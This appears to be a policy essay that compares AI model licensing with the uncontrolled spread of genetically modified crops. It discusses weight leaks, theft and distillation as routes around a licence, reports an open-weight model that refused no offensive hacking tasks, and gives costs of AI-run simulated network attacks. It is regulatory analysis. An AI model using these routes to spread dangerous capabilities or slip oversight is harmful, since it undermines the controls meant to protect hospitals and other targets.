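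Some activities should always need a licence, including publishing the weights of a model with a dangerous ability and giving such a model control of its own monitoring. The regulator could move other work down a tier as experience accumulated. For example, a developer might only need to notify the regulator of a new version of a licensed model that gained no dangerous ability, and hosted access under well-tested conditions might need only a permit.

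A licence could also cover some future changes. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues describe plans that let the US Food and Drug Administration approve certain updates to a medical device in advance. They doubt that the agency's approach to medical AI would suit frontier models, which have much broader uses. An AI regulator could limit such plans to changes that are easy to check, such as a stronger filter, and require a new assessment after any substantial further training.

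A regulator with these powers could misuse them, or loosen the rules under pressure from companies. The law should make loosening slower than tightening, because nobody can recall published weights. The regulator could tighten a rule at once, but the change would lapse after six months unless ministers confirmed it. It would have to publish its evidence and invite comments before loosening a rule. The legislature could cancel either kind of change, and developers could challenge either kind in court.

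Deadlines also need care. Guha and colleagues note that the Food and Drug Administration's median review time for drug applications fell from 2.8 years in 1986–1992 to about ten months for standard applications in 2018. They add that researchers think the agency may have saved time by relying on weaker evidence. An AI regulator should have deadlines, but an application should never be approved automatically because the regulator missed one.

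### Whether licensing would entrench the leading laboratories

Guha and colleagues argue that AI licensing could concentrate economic power in a few large companies. A big company can spread the cost of lawyers and testing over more sales, and lobby for standards that suit its own methods. If the requirements were too burdensome, the licence would in practice be a partial ban. They also think licensing would be easy to evade, especially from abroad, so law-abiding small firms might bear the cost while others ignored the rules.

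Australia's Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, warns in *Making the most of the AI opportunity* (2024) that early rules for general-purpose AI could create "vested interests who exploit the regulations and undermine competition". It recommends waiting to see which uses and harms develop. Waiting is sensible for most software but works badly for irreversible harm. The Commission also left artificial general intelligence out of its analysis.

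The seed industry's history partly supports the objection, although takeovers and patents also helped the large firms. Heisey and Schimmelpfennig found that bigger agricultural biotechnology firms tended to spend more on lobbying and campaign contributions. An AI regulator would face companies that are far richer than any seed company and have much more technical knowledge than the regulator's staff.

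Tiering is the best answer to concerns about the cost of approval, because most small developers would never need a full licence. A weaker answer is that a licence would be a small part of the cost of a frontier model, which holds only while dangerous models remain expensive to build. If approval cost $20 million, it would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion project but double the cost of a $20 million one.

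Tiering can even help newcomers. The first company to build a model with a new ability would face the slowest route and pay for much of the evidence. Once the regulator had used that case to set standard conditions, later companies could use a permit. Newcomers benefit only if the regulator publishes the conditions and lets them rely on the earlier evidence, which the first company will want to keep secret.

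Governments can also pay some of the cost. China and India have subsidised approval costs for their public research institutes and local companies, according to Phillips and Williams. An AI regulator could run the most expensive tests itself and charge according to the applicant's revenue.

None of this justifies exempting a small company whose model is dangerous. Guha and colleagues point out that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT, so a rule that covered only companies with many users would have missed it. Lower fees and free testing would reduce large laboratories' advantage without letting anyone skip the assessment.

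## How modified organisms have spread without permission

A modified plant makes its own seed, so anyone who has some can grow more without a licence or the developer's help. Some modified crops have escaped by accident, through stray pollen, leftover seed or mislabelled bags. Others have spread because farmers wanted them and planted them illegally.

GAO's *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2008), a study by the US Congress's audit office, lists six accidents between 2000 and 2008 in which unauthorised crops got into American food, animal feed, or crops grown for either. Government inspectors discovered one, a developer discovered another, and testing by outsiders revealed the other four. Federal agencies concluded that none had harmed people or animals, but several were very expensive.

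### StarLink maize

In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved StarLink maize for animal feed and industrial use only. The plant made an insect-killing protein, Cry9C, that might have caused allergies in people. The approval required the developer to get farmers to sign agreements to keep the crop out of food.

In September 2000 a laboratory working for a coalition of campaign groups found StarLink DNA in taco shells from a supermarket near Washington. Taylor and Tick report in *The StarLink Case* that the mill that ground the maize for the shells had bought only from farmers contracted to grow listed varieties, none of them modified. An executive at Aventis, which by then owned StarLink, said that some farmers had never known about the restriction or had forgotten it.

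EPA's *White Paper Concerning Dietary Exposure to Cry9C Protein Produced by StarLink Corn* (2008) records that farmers planted 350,000 acres of StarLink in 2000, less than half a percent of the country's maize. But grain stores mix maize from many farms, and companies had to recall more than 300 products. StarLink also turned up in Japan, which had not approved it for any use. One seed company found the StarLink protein, Cry9C, in a different hybrid that it had produced in 1998.

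The government bought StarLink from farmers at a premium, and Aventis agreed to reimburse it. By late October officials had traced all but 1.2 million of the 80 million bushels harvested. Mills and grain handlers later ran more than four million tests. EPA's high-end estimate of a person's daily intake of Cry9C fell from 57 micrograms in 2000 to 0.007 in 2006. The last confirmed positive test at an American mill was in 2003, according to the University of Hawaii.

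The cost is harder to establish. One study that GAO cites estimated that farmers lost between $26 million and $288 million in revenue in the first year. Another found that StarLink cut the price of maize by 6.8% for a year, or about $1.0 billion on a crop worth $15.2 billion. Federal price support may explain much of the gap, because the first study also estimated that the government paid farmers an extra $172 million to $776 million. Taxpayers may therefore have lost more than farmers. Aventis's StarLink subsidiary and a seed distributor's owner settled with farmers for $110 million, and Just Food reports a separate $9 million settlement with consumers.

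### LibertyLink rice

LL601, a rice that tolerates the weedkiller Liberty, never went on sale. Researchers grew it at a Louisiana State University facility between 1999 and 2001, and in 2006 traces of it appeared in Cheniere, a conventional long-grain variety. Bayer, which owned LL601, reported the contamination to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) that July. By then farmers had already grown the contaminated variety commercially, and plaintiffs later alleged that modified rice had reached more than 30% of American rice land, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bayer To Pay $750 Mln To Settle Genetic Rice Lawsuits*.

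Japan banned American long-grain rice, and new European testing rules in effect ended American rice sales to the EU. Rice futures fell by almost 14%. USDA approved LL601 in November 2006 because it closely resembled a rice the department had already cleared. The approval did not bring the buyers back, since importing countries applied their own rules.

USDA investigators never found out how LL601 got into Cheniere. *Noncompliance History*, published by APHIS, the USDA agency that regulates modified plants, says there was too little evidence to take any action against Bayer. But every verdict in the test cases found Bayer negligent, according to Endres and Johnson's *$750 Million Settlement in GM Rice Contamination* (2011). About 11,000 farmers had sued, according to DW's *GM rice settlement* (2011). Bayer CropScience (2011) agreed to pay growers up to $750 million while maintaining that it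 had acted responsibly.

Farmers could win lawsuits without proving exactly how the modified crop had escaped, so private lawsuits threatened Bayer much more than its regulator, USDA, did. The largest fine GAO found that USDA had imposed for breaking its field-trial rules was $500,000.

### Wheat and grass in Oregon

In spring 2013 a farmer in eastern Oregon sprayed an 80-acre field with the weedkiller glyphosate, and some of the wheat growing there survived. A university scientist tested the plants and alerted the government. The plants carried a modification that Monsanto had tested in wheat between 1998 and 2005 before giving up on selling it. Monsanto ran those tests at about 100 sites in 16 states, but none was in this field.

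After unapproved modified wheat was found in Oregon, Japan and South Korea suspended some wheat purchases for several months, although tests found no modified wheat on the market. The Congressional Research Service's *Unapproved Genetically Modified Wheat Discovered in Oregon and Montana* reports that Monsanto paid $2.1 million into a fund for farmers and $250,000 to growers' associations, plus legal costs, without admitting liability. USDA investigated for 16 months and produced a 12,842-page report, but Agri-Pulse (2014) quotes USDA's chief investigator as saying that the department could not tell how the wheat got there. In 2014 a different modified wheat appeared at a research station in Montana, 11 years after Monsanto's trials there had ended.

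The Oregon discovery depended on luck. The farmer noticed the plants only because he had used the one weedkiller they could survive, and wheat with a less obvious modification could have kept growing unnoticed. GAO found that USDA inspectors did not routinely test the DNA of plants around trial sites, so nobody knows how many escapes there have been.

An escaped lawn grass has been harder to remove than any of these crops. In 2003, wind carried seed from the Scotts Company's glyphosate-tolerant bentgrass out of an Oregon trial. Bentgrass lives for years, has tiny seeds and breeds with wild relatives. Scotts paid a $500,000 fine and sent people to find and destroy the plants. But the grass was still growing wild in 2017, when USDA decided to stop regulating it.

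### Smuggled soybeans in Brazil

Farmers in Rio Grande do Sul, Brazil's southernmost state, began planting Monsanto's glyphosate-tolerant soybeans illegally in about 1996. The seed came over the border from Argentina, where it was legal. Brazil's biosafety commission cleared the crop in 1998, but opponents blocked it in court.

The soybeans made weeding simpler and cheaper, since a farmer could spray a whole field with glyphosate without killing the crop. Soybeans also mostly pollinate themselves, so seed saved from one harvest keeps the trait for the next. A farmer who sows 70 kilograms on a hectare and harvests 2.5 tonnes has multiplied the seed about 36 times. If farmers replanted every bean, one smuggled tonne would become

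36⁴ ≈ 1.7 million tonnes

after four harvests, enough to plant 24 million hectares. That is more than all the soybeans Brazil was growing in 2003, though it is far slower than copying a file of model weights.

By 2003 illegal soybeans may have made up as much as 30% of Brazil's crop, according to an estimate in Just Food. That year the government legalised them by decree rather than try to destroy them. A decree in March let farmers sell the harvest, and another in September let them plant again. The acting president, José Alencar, signed the second after three days' hesitation and acknowledged that it "contradicts Brazilian legislation", according to a news report republished by GMWatch. A 2005 law made the legalisation permanent.

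Farmers caught with illegal soybeans lost access to cheap government loans. But eFeedLink's *Brazil to swap illegal GM soy for legal ones* (2006) reports that, after weeks of lobbying, the government agreed to exchange their illegal seed for legal modified seed. Meanwhile, smugglers had moved on to modified maize. Some farmers stayed outside the official seed trade even after legalisation. In a 2025 industry study described in AgriBrasilis' *Illegal Seeds Market in Brazil Reaches 11% of Soybean Area*, illegal seed covered 28% of the soybean area in Rio Grande do Sul. This suggests that farmers who can copy seed will often do so even when they can buy it legally, though the figure does not measure unapproved modifications.

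### Illegal cotton in India

In 2001 Indian officials learned that farmers in Gujarat were growing an unapproved insect-resistant cotton on roughly 10,000 hectares. The national regulator ordered the crop destroyed, but most of it survived. In 2002 the government approved insect-resistant cotton from a different company.

India has not legalised a later type of cotton that also tolerates glyphosate. Meeting minutes cited in FactChecker's *Top Official Wrong On Claim About Herbicide Tolerant Cotton* show that the regulator heard about illegal sales in 2009, although its chair claimed in 2017 that the news was recent. By the 2017–18 season, nearly a million farmers were planting this cotton. The director general of a seed industry federation later told Telangana Today that it would cover about 2.4 million of the country's 12 million hectares of cotton. The federation's members lose sales to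 illegal seed, so they have a reason to emphasise the problem, but no official survey offers a better figure.

Farmers buy the seed mainly to save labour, because weeding a cotton field by hand takes many days of work. They spent about five billion rupees on it in the year of that estimate. A reporter for Down To Earth's *Silent spread* found packets of it on sale in an ordinary shop, whose owner admitted that selling them was technically illegal.

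Authorities have enforced the rules, but on a small scale compared with illegal sales. A minister told the Lok Sabha (2019), the lower house of parliament, that police in Maharashtra had opened 20 cases and the state had seized 9,387 packets and about a tonne of loose seed. India's National Seed Association later put illegal sales at 7.5 million packets in one year, up from three million the year before. The packets seized in Maharashtra would be about 0.3% of even the lower figure. A government committee began investigating in 2018, and in February 2025 members of parliament were still asking why the cotton had no approval.

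### Finding and removing a modified crop

Officials can recover an escaped crop partly because seed is a physical thing that someone has to store and move, and in most places it multiplies only once or twice a year. In 2002 USDA inspectors found stray maize, modified to make a protein for a pig vaccine, in an American soybean field. The farmer harvested the field before the developer had removed the maize, but officials traced the load to a single grain store before it was distributed more widely, and ordered the destruction of all 500,000 bushels there.

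Tests have to distinguish one modification from another. The most precise tests detect the point where the inserted DNA joins the plant's own, because the same gene sits in a different place in each modified line. To design such a test, a laboratory needs the DNA sequence and a sample, which usually come from the developer. GAO noted in 2008 that American developers supplied both voluntarily.

USDA's test for the Oregon wheat reliably finds one modified kernel in 200. Inspectors can search for rarer contamination by testing several batches. If one kernel in 1,000 is modified, a batch of 200 has only an 18% chance of containing one. Fifteen batches, or 3,000 kernels, have a

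1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

chance. No practical amount of sampling can prove that a shipload contains none.

Governments therefore have to decide how much accidental mixing to accept.

| Rule | Threshold |
|---|---|
| EU and Japan, unapproved GMO in food | Zero |
| EU, animal feed containing certain GMOs still awaiting approval | 0.1% |
| EU, approved GMO in food without a label | 0.9% of an ingredient |
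| Australia, approved GMO in food without a label | 1% of an ingredient |
| Japan, approved maize or soybeans in food without a label | 5% of an ingredient |
| Limit that Aventis sought for StarLink and EPA never adopted | 20 parts per billion of Cry9C, or about one kernel in 800 |

In practice, "zero" means an amount too small for the best available test to detect, so a zero-tolerance rule gets stricter as tests improve, even if the law doesn't change.

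Gene editing is weakening this kind of control. GAO's *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) reports that many edited crops are indistinguishable from ordinary ones.

Separate supply chains make a recall smaller. StarLink maize spread widely because the American grain trade treated all maize as interchangeable, and EPA responded by refusing to approve any more modified crops for animal feed alone. However, keeping crops separate costs money, so someone has to want it enough to pay.

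A solvent company can pay for tests, buy back grain and compensate farmers, as Aventis did. Suing a neighbour is less likely to succeed. In 2014 an organic farmer in Western Australia lost his case against a neighbour whose licensed modified canola had blown onto his land, and he lost again on appeal. In India the sellers of illegal cotton are often small and hard to trace, so suing them is rarely worthwhile.

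### Rules at the border

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty in force since 2003, covers trade in living modified organisms. More than 170 countries and the EU belong to it. Its main procedure is advance informed agreement. Before the first shipment of an organism meant for release into the environment, such as seed for planting, the exporter must notify the importing country and supply a risk assessment. The importer has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days to decide, and the exporter can't treat silence as consent.

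Organisms for contained use don't need this agreement if the work meets the importing country's standards, although that country can still require its own permit. A laboratory can therefore import a modified mouse without the notice that a seed company would have to give. Grain for food, feed or processing is also exempt from the full procedure. A country that approves such a crop must tell the others within 15 days through a shared database, and each of them decides whether to accept it. This exemption is weak because grain sold as feed is often living seed that a farmer can plant.

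The United States, Canada, Argentina and Australia, all major grain exporters, have not joined the treaty, but their exporters must still obey the laws of member countries they ship to. A member that receives an illegal shipment can also ask the country of origin to take it back or destroy it, if that country is a member too. Brazil could not have used this rule against Argentina, and the smugglers would not have sent a notification.

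A modified crop can disrupt trade even when nobody breaks the law. American regulators approved Syngenta's Viptera maize in 2010, and farmers planted it before China had approved it for import. China began turning away shipments in late 2013 and approved the maize a year later. According to the University of Maryland, Syngenta settled the resulting American claims for $1.51 billion, twice the limit of the rice settlement. A settlement that large gives seed companies a strong reason to wait for approval in importing countries as well as at home.

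### Why accidents were easier to contain

Almost nobody wanted StarLink or LL601 in their grain. Buyers paid for tests, farmers wanted their markets back, and the developers faced lawsuits until the problem was gone. Farmers in Brazil and India, by contrast, benefited from the illegal soybeans and cotton they grew. Their customers had little reason to object, since the EU and China already accepted the same soybeans for food and feed, and textile mills buy cotton fibre, which contains no living seed.

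Regulators often played only a modest part in these recoveries. Outsiders usually reported the problem, and the source of the rice and of the Oregon wheat remains unknown. But field-trial permits left a record of who had grown which crop and where, which let investigators match the Oregon plants to Monsanto. Nobody keeps such a record for cotton seed sold illegally in Maharashtra.

A rough comparison with Argentina suggests that Brazil's ban slowed the spread of glyphosate-tolerant soybeans, but was only part of the reason they spread more slowly there. Argentina allowed them in 1996, and within about six years they made up more than 90% of its soybean crop. In Brazil, where they were illegal, their share was perhaps 30% after seven years. Climate and geography also mattered, because soybeans respond to the length of the day and Argentine varieties grow poorly in Brazil's tropical north.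 In Rio Grande do Sul, where those varieties grow well, most farmers had switched despite the ban. To spread the trait further north, breeders had to cross it into local varieties, and the ban held this back because established seed companies would not sell the new varieties without approval.

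## How copying and falling costs weaken an AI licence

People who smuggled soybeans into Brazil had to wait for a harvest before they had more seed to sell, and one tonne would have needed four harvests to become two million tonnes. Model weights can be copied much faster. An office connection that carries a billion bits a second can send the 10¹² bytes of a 500-billion-weight model in 8,000 seconds, or just over two hours. If everyone who had the file sent it to one more person in each round of 8,000 seconds, there would be two million copies after 21 rounds, which is less than two days.

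Running a copied AI model is harder than copying it, because running it takes one or two large AI servers, much as growing seed takes land. But people can rent servers by the hour from providers in many countries.

### Four ways past a licence

A licensed model can spread if a thief steals its weights or its developer publishes them. Other developers can also produce new models with similar abilities, either by training them on the licensed model's answers, which is called distillation, or by working independently.

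| Route | Cost of spreading it | Speed | How an authority might find out | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified seed | Land, labour and a season | One or two generations a year | DNA tests on plants or grain | Possible but slow |
| Stolen weights | Almost nothing per copy | Hours | The developer's access logs | Only by finding every copy |
| Published weights | Almost nothing per copy | Hours | The publication itself | None |
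| Distillation | Fees for the answers, and a training run | Weeks or months | Unusual bulk use of the original model | The original developer has nothing to recall |
| Independent reproduction | A development project that gets cheaper each year | Months or years | The new developer's announcement, or inspection of its computers | The original developer has nothing to recall |

The best-known leak of model weights involved Meta's first LLaMA model. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but people kept sharing them. The leak did not require a break-in, because many approved researchers already had the weights. An authority that let a developer give weights to vetted organisations would take the same risk. Hosted access avoids that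 risk because the developer keeps the weights.

That leak was at least public. A government or gang that stole weights for its own use would keep the theft secret, and it might never be discovered.

Publication is the route a licence can control most directly, because a known developer does it openly. Some developers publish weights with hardly any safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it. But refusing permission to publish would mean losing the benefits of open weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that users can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it, and rely on it without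 worrying that the developer will change or retire it.

Distillation is cheap compared with developing a frontier model. A million answers averaging 5,000 tokens each, at an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, would cost $125,000. A competitor would also need a decent model of its own to train on those answers. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China jointly concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Both committees' chairmen are Republicans who want tougher policy towards China. Nobody outside the Chinese companies can easily measure how much of a model's ability came from distillation.

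A developer can also improve a model without copying anyone or training a new one from scratch. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that its August 2026 model, GLM-5.3, uses the same base as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and that "every gain comes from post-training". Post-training, the work done after a model has learned to predict text, can itself use a lot of computing. But an authority that licensed only models trained from scratch would have missed GLM-5.3.

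### How far behind open models are

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about three months behind the best public closed model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on an index that combines many tests. The first public closed model to score as high as Kimi K3.1 Pro was Claude Fable 5.1, which had done so 93 days earlier.

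The gap looked wider in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) compared models for the research group Epoch AI in October. The best open-weight model in their comparison, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) placed it between closed models from March and April, and reported that the leading closed models had reached 171. Some of the scores came from only a few tests.

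Other estimates come from AISI, CAISI (the US government's centre for testing AI) and *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to May | General | The best available | 4 months on average | Edwards and Emberson |
| June | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
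| June | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | CAISI |
| July | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| October | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Lee and Barry |
| 3 December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months | Raschka |

Part of the difference comes from the end date used to measure the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day every day because no better open model appeared. Lee and Barry measured to October, but measuring to August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, would give a lag of four or five months.

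How far open models lag behind closed ones also depends on the skill measured. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's model matched a closed model from June on three simulated networks. The Moonshot model's cybersecurity lag was therefore about five months when its weights were released, compared with two months on Raschka's general index.

Distillation may explain some of this. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a competitor that trains on Claude's answers would collect few examples of that skill. NIST, the US standards agency, found that Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, never achieved the most serious kind of software exploit in 41 attempts, while the strongest models averaged 20. If The Decoder is right, safeguards on a hosted model also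 slow the spread of dangerous skills to other models. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 had a shorter lag in cybersecurity than in general ability, so blocked answers are at most part of the explanation.

Published tests can also overstate how capable open models are, because developers can train for the tests. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, estimated that open models lag by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions.

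It is also unclear whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind, measured by the length of task a model can complete. That length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so open models would catch up in about 11 months if both trends continued. But Mozilla campaigns for open software, and AISI's December results suggest that the cybersecurity gap has stayed about the same since July.

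A licensing authority would need to know the lag for the particular dangerous ability, measured from when the first developer finished its model. Raschka counted only public models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. An authority that began its review during training would therefore have more time than his 93-day lag suggests. If it waited until the developer was ready to release, a 40-week review would take about three times as long as that lag.

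### What falling costs do to a slow review

The lag depends on well-funded followers such as Moonshot. How soon many smaller groups can build a similar model depends more on how fast training costs fall.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated how quickly better methods reduce the computing needed for a given capability. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They measured how much the score rose with extra computing within families of models trained by the same method, then calculated how much frontier models had improved each year beyond what extra computing explained. Their central estimate is that the computing needed falls by a factor of six each year.

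If a capability costs $1 billion to train today and the cost falls at that rate, it will cost $10 million after

ln(100) ÷ ln(6) ≈ 2.6 years.

Australia has proposed a limit of 200 business days, or about 40 weeks, for deciding on releases that need full public consultation. During a review of that length, the computing required would fall by a factor of

6^(40/52) ≈ 4.

The same capability would then cost about $250 million, and more companies could afford to build it than when the review began.

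The sixfold rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues had enough data for only three families of models, all from Meta, and the central rates for these were fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold. Their full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Time from $1 billion to $10 million | Cost after a 40-week review |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 6.6 years | $590 million |
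| Fourfold | 3.3 years | $340 million |
| Sixfold | 2.6 years | $250 million |
| Twentyfold | 1.5 years | $100 million |

The calculation assumes that computing is the only cost, that its price stays the same, that progress continues at a constant rate, and that better methods reach other developers. Followers would take longer if a laboratory kept its methods secret, and less time if chips became cheaper. Ho and colleagues warn that progress may be faster at some scales of training than at others, and an average over many benchmarks may not apply to a particular dangerous skill. They also excluded distilled models, so a follower that uses distillation could catch up sooner than calculated.

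Even if costs fall twofold a year, a licensing rule that covers only projects costing more than $100 million would, after 3.3 years, stop covering a capability that costs $1 billion today. If costs fall sixfold a year, this would happen after 1.3 years. A compute threshold has the same problem.

The cost of running a model also matters. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year (*Open-weight models*). AISI estimated that attempting a long simulated attack on a company network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' listed prices. Neither model completed the attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

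### Physical assets and the encryption precedent

Vermeer argues that governments control a technology best through its physical parts. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have concentrated on fissile material, weapons tests and missiles, which inspectors can count or detect. Governments also guard the knowledge of how to build a bomb, but a leak is irreversible and another country's scientists can work it out for themselves.

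His main cautionary example is encryption. Until the 1970s, strong encryption was mostly a government tool. Academics then invented public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried and failed to stop the National Science Foundation from funding such research. In 1979 the agencies began talks with universities that led to an agreement on limited security reviews of research papers.

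That agreement ended as commercial encryption grew. For two decades, the restrictions that Daniel Bernstein challenged in court generally barred companies from exporting strong encryption products unless they kept a spare key for the authorities. Banks, hospitals and online shops increasingly needed encryption, and American software firms lost sales to foreign rivals. In 1996 the US National Academies concluded that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages, and within a few years the government had dropped most of the restrictions.

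Vermeer thinks the export controls probably slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but the people the government worried about most could still get it. The controls also left security weaknesses behind. Engineers had built weak "export-grade" options into some standards, and in 2023 researchers found a related flaw in a radio system used by police and emergency services.

An encryption program ran on any personal computer, so once someone had the software there was no scarce equipment left to control. A frontier model, by contrast, still needs specialised servers to run and thousands of chips to train. Vermeer warns that hardware controls may stop working if people can eventually build dangerous models on general-purpose computers.

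### Licensing chips, data centres and power

A rough calculation shows how physical a frontier training run is. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and does useful work 40% of the time. A run of 10²⁶ operations then takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds.

The developer needs about 32,000 chips to finish in 90 days. Each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, so together they draw about 45 megawatts. A site of that size needs a large grid connection and is hard to hide.

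| Asset | What a licence could require | What would get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Permission to buy or export large numbers; a register of owners | Smuggled chips, chips sold earlier, and servers rented abroad |
| Data centres | Identity checks on big customers; logs of large computing jobs | Small jobs, and large ones split between several providers |
| Electricity | Notice of very large new connections | Training at a site that also answers customers' requests |

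Chips are the best point of control because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese developers still produced the leading open-weight model of December 2026, so the restrictions did not prevent near-frontier work. They may have slowed it, but nobody knows how far Chinese developers such as Moonshot would have got with unlimited chips.

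Data centres are a better place to attach conditions. A provider already knows who pays for its servers and how many each customer uses, so it could report any job above a set size to the authority. Electricity records are much less informative, because training a model and answering customers both use power. They are useful mainly for finding large undeclared sites.

Hardware controls work best against the next frontier model, but they weaken for any given capability as the computing needed to reach it falls. If that falls sixfold a year, the 32,000-chip run above would need only about 900 chips after two years and draw a little over one megawatt, as many ordinary industrial sites do. An authority could lower its reporting limit to keep covering the capability, but it would then have to examine far more harmless projects.

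Hardware licences also do little about a single stolen or downloaded copy, because a gang needs only a server or two to run it. But they could limit the scale of an attack. If two servers can run 50 agents at once, a gang with two servers could attack 50 hospitals at the same time. Running 100,000 agents would take 4,000 servers, which a data centre's operator would probably notice.

Licensing hardware can therefore only partly replace control over copies. It can delay the training of new models and restrict very large operations, but it would not protect a hospital from a small group using an open-weight model. Similarly, licensing greenhouses would not have stopped Indian farmers from planting illegal genetically modified cotton.

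### Models from abroad

A country that trains no frontier models can still license other activities within its borders, such as selling hosted access to its residents, operating a large data centre, or connecting a model to a hospital or power grid. A foreign developer that ignored these rules could lose revenue from its local customers. The country could also make prompt incident reporting a condition of selling hosted access, which would have helped Australia after the Medicare breach.

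A law against importing model weights would be much harder to enforce than one against importing modified seed. Customs officers can search a shipment of seed, but a download looks like any other internet traffic. The developer may also have no office, customers or contract in the country.

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes three companies that congressional committees examined in their November 2026 report. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers owned by US providers. One system handles about 80,000 customer conversations a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. A licence that bound only developers would therefore not have covered either company's use of the models, and export controls on chips would not have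 stopped them from using models that already existed.

Companies use these models because they are good and cheap. Mozilla's chief technology officer said in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheaper models can handle many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the cost. The House Homeland Security Committee found that the United States had no open-weight alternative competitive on price and performance.

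The committees compare Chinese models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers kept buying after Congress warned about it in 2012. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports their warning that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions. The comparison is only partly convincing. A company can switch models by changing software, without sending workers up masts to replace antennas, although it may need to rebuild and retest everything it had customised. But copied files are harder for an inspector to find than antennas, and the committees concluded that much of the use of these models is hard to track.

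The report recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. Restrictions on use are practical for contractors and power companies because they are easy to locate, are audited and have something to lose if they break the rules. These restrictions would reduce dependence on foreign software, but would not stop criminals from downloading the models.

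The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a September bill to encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Mozilla reports that the US government considered banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

Foreign releases also reduce what a domestic refusal can achieve. Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the leading American open model, on 1 December 2026. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available for almost four weeks and was stronger by Raschka's measure. If an American authority had refused Amazon a licence because of Ergo's general ability, anyone who wanted that ability could have downloaded Kimi instead. A refusal would have achieved more if Ergo had a particular dangerous skill that Kimi lacked.

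An agreement between countries would help most, because a developer refused a licence in one country could not then publish its model in another. Not every country would need to join, since only a few have companies that can train models near the frontier, though that number will grow as training costs fall.

### When a delay is useful

Supporters of licensing can accept all this and still argue that a delay is valuable. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as "preparation time", during which defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equivalent models without safeguards.

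In June 2026, Uren (2026) agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that governments could no longer restrict powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users (*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*). That is true of any ability already in an open-weight model, but not necessarily of newer ones, because each new ability takes time to reach open-weight models. In December, neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor the closed model it matched could complete AISI's hardest simulated network, so the most dangerous skills were not yet freely available.

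Whether a review period helps depends on who has access to the model during it. Suppose a developer finishes a powerful hacking model in January, and an independent competitor will publish the weights of an equivalent in June. A 40-week review that gave nobody access would last until October. Attackers would have the competitor's model four months before the licensed one became available, and hospitals would have lost the chance to prepare. If the licensing authority gave vetted defenders access in January, they would have a five-month head start.

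Suppose instead that the competitor needs to distil the first model, can start only when the public gets access, and then takes five months. Postponing public access from January to April moves the open-weight release from June to September, so vetted defenders who get access in January have eight months to prepare. Delaying public access therefore helps most when competitors depend on copying, and adds little to defenders' preparation time when competitors would succeed without it. An authority will rarely know which case applies, so it should give defenders access as early as it safely can and run the rest of the review at the same time.

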